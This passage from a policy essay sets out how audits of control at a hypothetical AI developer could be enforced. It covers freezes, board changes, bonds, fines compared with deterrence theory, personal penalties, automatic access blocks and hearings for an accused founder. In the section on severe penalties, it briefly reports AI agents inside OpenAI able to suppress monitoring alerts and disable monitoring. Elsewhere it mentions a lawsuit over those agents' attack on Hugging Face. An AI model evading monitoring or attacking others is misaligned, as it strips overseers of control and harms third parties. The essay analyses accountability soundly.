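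**Wider access.** Larkfield could give its safety committee's staff an account on the strongest model and still leave the founder with 500 times as much computing power, if the founder can use 5,000 chips and the staff can use ten. The order should therefore specify computing power as well as accounts. Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, especially with a model withheld for safety reasons. If the aim is to remove one person's private advantage, cutting the founder's access may be safer than adding 50 users.

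**Independent directors.** Adding outsiders to a board may weaken a controlling group less than replacing one of its members. In the earlier calculation, the founder, the president and the early investor voted together and held 64% of the Banzhaf power on Larkfield's seven-member board. If two outsiders joined, making nine directors, the group would be critical in 50 cases and each of the six outsiders in ten, giving the group 50 of 110, or 45% of the power. If an outsider replaced the president instead, the remaining pair would be critical in 20 cases and each of the five outsiders in eight, giving the pair 20 of 60, or 33%. In both cases the founder could still remove the new directors, so the order would have to protect them, as the Facebook settlement protected its privacy committee.

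**A freeze** is the only change on the list that can work within hours, so it suits a dispute over deleting training records or giving one person sole use of a new model. The auditor could ask for a freeze, but someone else should decide, because an auditor who can stop the company's work has become one of its managers. A freeze must not prevent anyone from shutting down a model, repairing a security flaw or delaying a release. A group of executives could also use a freeze against their rivals, so the arbitrator should hear both sides within two working days and lift the freeze after ten unless a court extends it.

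## Sanctions and when they deter

An order to restore an approval at Larkfield will change little if the founder loses nothing by ignoring it. How much the founder can lose depends on who has the power to punish. The state sanctions in the table below already exist for other kinds of misconduct, while the contractual ones are proposals for an audit of control.

| Who imposes it | Sanction | Trigger | Weak point |
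|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Withholds or withdraws its assurance | The auditor's own judgement | The founder may not need the assurance |
| Holder of a bond | Pays out money that the company deposited earlier | An arbitrator's ruling | The money belongs to the company, not the founder |
| Investors | Refuse further money, or reduce the founder's votes | Terms in a contract or the charter | They may prefer profit to a fight |
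| Insurers | Raise the price of cover or end it | A failed or missing audit | The company may manage without cover |
| Customers | Suspend or cancel purchases | Terms in their contracts | They may have no good alternative |
| The state | Fines, bans directors, suspends activities, prosecutes | A breach of the law | Bypassing a company's own rules may be lawful |

An auditor's refusal does more harm to a developer where the law requires an audit, as Illinois will from 2028. Few auditors are likely to qualify at first, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so a developer whose auditor withdrew might struggle to find another in time.

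A bond would add a financial penalty to the auditor's disapproval. Suppose Larkfield deposits $100 million with a bank, which pays $20 million to a charity each time an arbitrator confirms that the founder bypassed an approval. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, and the loss caused by a bypassed approval is hard to estimate.

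Investors could demand a more fitting sanction, a clause in Larkfield's charter that turns the founder's ten-vote shares into one-vote shares once an arbitrator confirms a serious finding. The founder would keep every share but fall from 63.8% of the votes to 15%, and so lose the power to replace the directors. Some companies' charters already convert such shares after a fixed number of years, or when the founder dies or leaves. The founder would have to agree to the clause, and would be most likely to agree when Larkfield needed money.

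Insurers have less power to sanction developers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the company warned in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of public contracts and to require frontier developers selling to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. The US government, a very large customer, could then withhold contracts as a sanction. Because it told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models during a dispute over the models' limits, whether a developer meets the audit condition should depend only on the audit.

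### What the maximum fines are worth

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described a calculating offender as someone who compares the expected gain from a violation with the expected penalty. An auditor makes the same comparison when weighing a contract against the risk of a re-check. If p is the chance of detection, S the penalty and G the expected gain, the penalty deters only if p × S is greater than G, so S must exceed G ÷ p. Deterring a violation worth $50 million, with a 10% chance of detection, therefore requires a penalty of more than $500 million.

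The fines in American AI law are far below that. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) will let the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a developer just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected cost of that fine is $100,000, less than many of the developer's engineers earn in a year.

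Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two maximums, and California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The EU's *Article 101* ties the maximum to the size of the company.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later ones | Share of revenue at 500 million a year | Share at 50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
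| California | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | 3% | 3% |

For the larger company, a 10% chance of the EU maximum has an expected cost of €150 million, though the Commission must first show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The American amounts are negligible for a company that size. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), so it took in about $1 million every eight minutes.

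Legislators chose these low figures deliberately. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's bill also started at $10 million, as noted in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic has since proposed federal penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. These would cost Anthropic itself far more than the state penalties do.

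How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum fine for each one. All three states can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. Suppose Larkfield's framework included the rule on approvals. If a New York court treated each of the founder's 14 unguarded runs as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 13, or $40 million in total. If the court treated the runs as one continuing violation, the maximum would be $1 million.

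Illinois can also fine a developer that skips its yearly audit. If an audit costs $8 million, the invented price used earlier, Larkfield would save money by skipping every audit, even if it were caught and fined every time. Its reputation would suffer, but that sanction would come from the public rather than the state.

A legislature can also raise the chance of detection. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors in which a company caught working unsafely has to slow down instead of paying a fine. At some levels of risk, companies worked safely only when their auditors were able to catch them. The benefit shrank when the model had about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number at the frontier. Bova also warns against paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch, because good auditors who deter violations would find few to be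 paid for and stop investing in better methods. This is one reason to send the money from Larkfield's bond to a charity and not to the auditor.

### Who pays when a company is fined

Larkfield's founder owns 15% of the shares, so a $1 million fine would reduce the founder's wealth by about $150,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the founder's expected loss is $15,000. Other shareholders, who may have known nothing about the violation, pay the remaining 85% of the fine. A hired chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would lose $1,000. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI's business, so it would bear roughly a quarter of any fine on the company.

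State officials can seek more than fines, but they still tend to target the company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

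The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the Foundation, the business and 100 "Does" (placeholders for defendants the state may identify later), but no executives. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, seeks orders against five AI companies. The groups rely on a general consumer law because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their AI laws and California lets only its attorney general seek fines. California does let safety staff sue employers that retaliate against them.

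Even having to pay a fine in full might not deter a founder who wants power more than money. A successful attempt to take control could also leave nobody able to punish the founder. If q is the chance of this outcome, p the chance of detection and S the penalty, the expected penalty falls to (1 − q) × p × S. With a $1 billion personal penalty and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $400 million for a founder who puts q at 20% and $50 million for one who puts it at 90%. Sanctions deter founders least when they are most confident of success, so penalties have to apply to early steps, such as switching off a usage log, while somebody can still hold the founder to account.

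### Penalties on individuals

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company to certify its financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and wilfully doing so up to 20 years and $5 million. A new law could make Larkfield's founder certify each quarter that nobody had used the strongest models without the required approvals. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the founder knew the certification was false, which is much easier than proving a plan to take power.

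Convicting a chief executive of false certification is still difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial for it. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge. Prosecutors have seldom used the offence since. A log showing activity from Scrushy's own user account might have persuaded the jury more than testimony from subordinates who had made deals with the prosecution.

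The act also lets the SEC recover a year of bonuses and share profits from the two top executives if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts. The SEC first recovered money from an individual this way in 2007, when William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, settled a case over backdated share options for $468 million in total. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to take back excess bonuses after a correction, even from executives who did nothing wrong, and are barred from compensating them for the loss. Neither rule would apply to Larkfield's founder, since secret use of a model doesn't make the accounts wrong. A contract could require repayment for secret use as well, but losing a bonus may not deter a founder whose wealth is in shares.

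Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, is meant to settle in advance who will answer for a failure. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In the regime's best-known case, which is also the most relevant to an audit that depends on informants, regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. He kept his job for another three years. Fines on senior managers have been rare, and some have been small. In 2023 a regulator fined the former technology chief of TSB bank £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts.

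The written statements may do more good than the fines, because they stop managers from blaming one another. Larkfield's decision table could serve the same purpose. In Illinois, auditors will have to assess whether a developer has appointed senior people to carry out its safety rules and given them enough authority, but the developer will still pay the fines.

Regulators use bans much more often. British authorities disqualify roughly a thousand company directors a year, for between 2 and 15 years each, and the SEC obtained 124 bans on directors and executives in the year to September 2024. Most of the British cases involve small, failed companies. Leaders of valuable companies can negotiate to avoid a ban. In September 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over misleading posts about taking Tesla, his car company, private, and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. They settled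 two days later. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. Losing the chairmanship was probably more useful than the fines for limiting one person's control, because it separated the roles of chairman and chief executive, which Larkfield's founder still combines.

### Suspending access before the harm

Personal penalties usually come late. In January 2020, a federal regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from the banking industry, more than three years after he left the bank. For AI, a sanction that takes effect within minutes would be more useful, even if much milder.

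Larkfield could build a sanction into its systems. The software would not start an unguarded run without two valid approvals and a working log. If somebody switched off the log, everyone, including the founder, would lose unguarded access until it was running again. The sanction would take effect without anyone needing the courage to accuse the founder.

In Becker's comparison, such a block lowers the expected gain instead of raising the penalty. If it stopped 80% of attempts at the violation worth $50 million, the expected gain would fall to $10 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed for deterrence would then fall from $500 million to $100 million.

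Congress introduced automatic sanctions for American banks in 1991, after regulators had been slow to act against failing savings banks. Regulators must impose set restrictions as a bank's capital shrinks, and must normally close the bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. The GAO found in 2011 that the scheme had not prevented widespread losses after the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. Larkfield should therefore use earlier triggers, such as a missing approval or a gap in the log.

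Automatic blocks also sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If the software wrongly blocked 0.1% of Larkfield's 100,000 yearly uses, this would happen about twice a week. Staff could tolerate that if a duty manager outside the founder's reporting line could restore access within the hour. Like a freeze, the block should not interfere with shutdowns or emergency repairs.

Anthropic has proposed giving the state comparable legal authority to block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, with safeguards against officials who misuse it. That authority might not apply to a safe model that only one person can direct.

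### What severe penalties discourage

Staff who expect punishment write less down and tell an auditor less. Bonta's lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers might prefer silence. Boone reports that Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing. But he also accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying nothing carries a legal risk too.

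American aviation handles this by separating mistakes from deliberate acts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Under the same rule at Larkfield, an administrator who promptly reported granting access without a second approval could be protected, but the founder who requested the access could not.

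Companies may also refuse to let auditors in. Evaluators enter AI companies by agreement, and few chief executives would invite someone whose report could trigger a $20 million payment. For the EU's own evaluations, a developer that denies the Commission access to a model risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules. Until a law requires audits of control, penalties in audit contracts will probably have to start small.

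Large penalties also tend to go unused when they would hurt many bystanders. A lifetime ban on Larkfield's founder could wipe out much of the company's value and the savings of staff who own shares, so directors and officials would look for reasons not to impose it. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a ladder of sanctions that starts with persuasion and rises only if the offender does not respond. A ladder for Larkfield might look like this.

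| Finding | Sanction | Who decides | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest lapse that someone reported promptly | Correction, with no penalty | Safety committee | Nobody |
| Repeated late approvals for the same person | Loss of part of a bonus | Outside directors | Arbitrator |
| A deliberate bypass | Three months without access to the strongest models, and a payment from the bond | Arbitrator | Panel of three other arbitrators |
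| A further bypass after a warning, altered logs or retaliation | Conversion of the founder's ten-vote shares | Panel of three arbitrators | Court, on limited grounds |
| A secret loyalty, or defiance of a court order | Ban or prosecution, where the law allows it | Court | Higher court |

### A hearing for the accused

An ambitious colleague could use any of these sanctions against a rival. Suppose Larkfield's president wants the founder's job and persuades an administrator to run the strongest model 14 times from the founder's account. If the audit led directly to a ban on the founder, it would help the president take over the company. The evidence should therefore include records that the accuser does not control, such as door-pass logs or the location of the device. The accuser also should not be given the founder's access while the case is open.

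The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman shows the risk of imposing a sanction before explaining it. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" but gave the public almost no detail, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. A hearing might not have saved the board's decision, but it would have given staff and investors a basis for judging it.

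Public authorities must already hear the accused before imposing penalties. The European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply before it imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The possibility of an increase should discourage appeals filed only to cause delay. In Illinois, the attorney general has to sue for the large penalties, and even the $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement requires notice and a hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people accused of fraud by the SEC have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties, so a federal AI agency might face similar limits.

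An appeal can reduce a sanction without overturning it. A British regulator banned Jes Staley from senior financial jobs and fined him £1.8 million for approving a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

At Larkfield, the founder should see the evidence, with witnesses' names removed where possible, and answer it before an arbitrator whom neither side can dismiss. Access can be suspended before that hearing, because the arbitrator can lift the suspension within days if the accusation is false. The conversion of shares should wait until the founder has used up every appeal. Otherwise, new directors might sell the company before the founder wins an appeal, and restoring the founder's votes would then come too late to prevent the sale. Until the appeals end, the founder should be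 unable to use the extra votes to remove directors.
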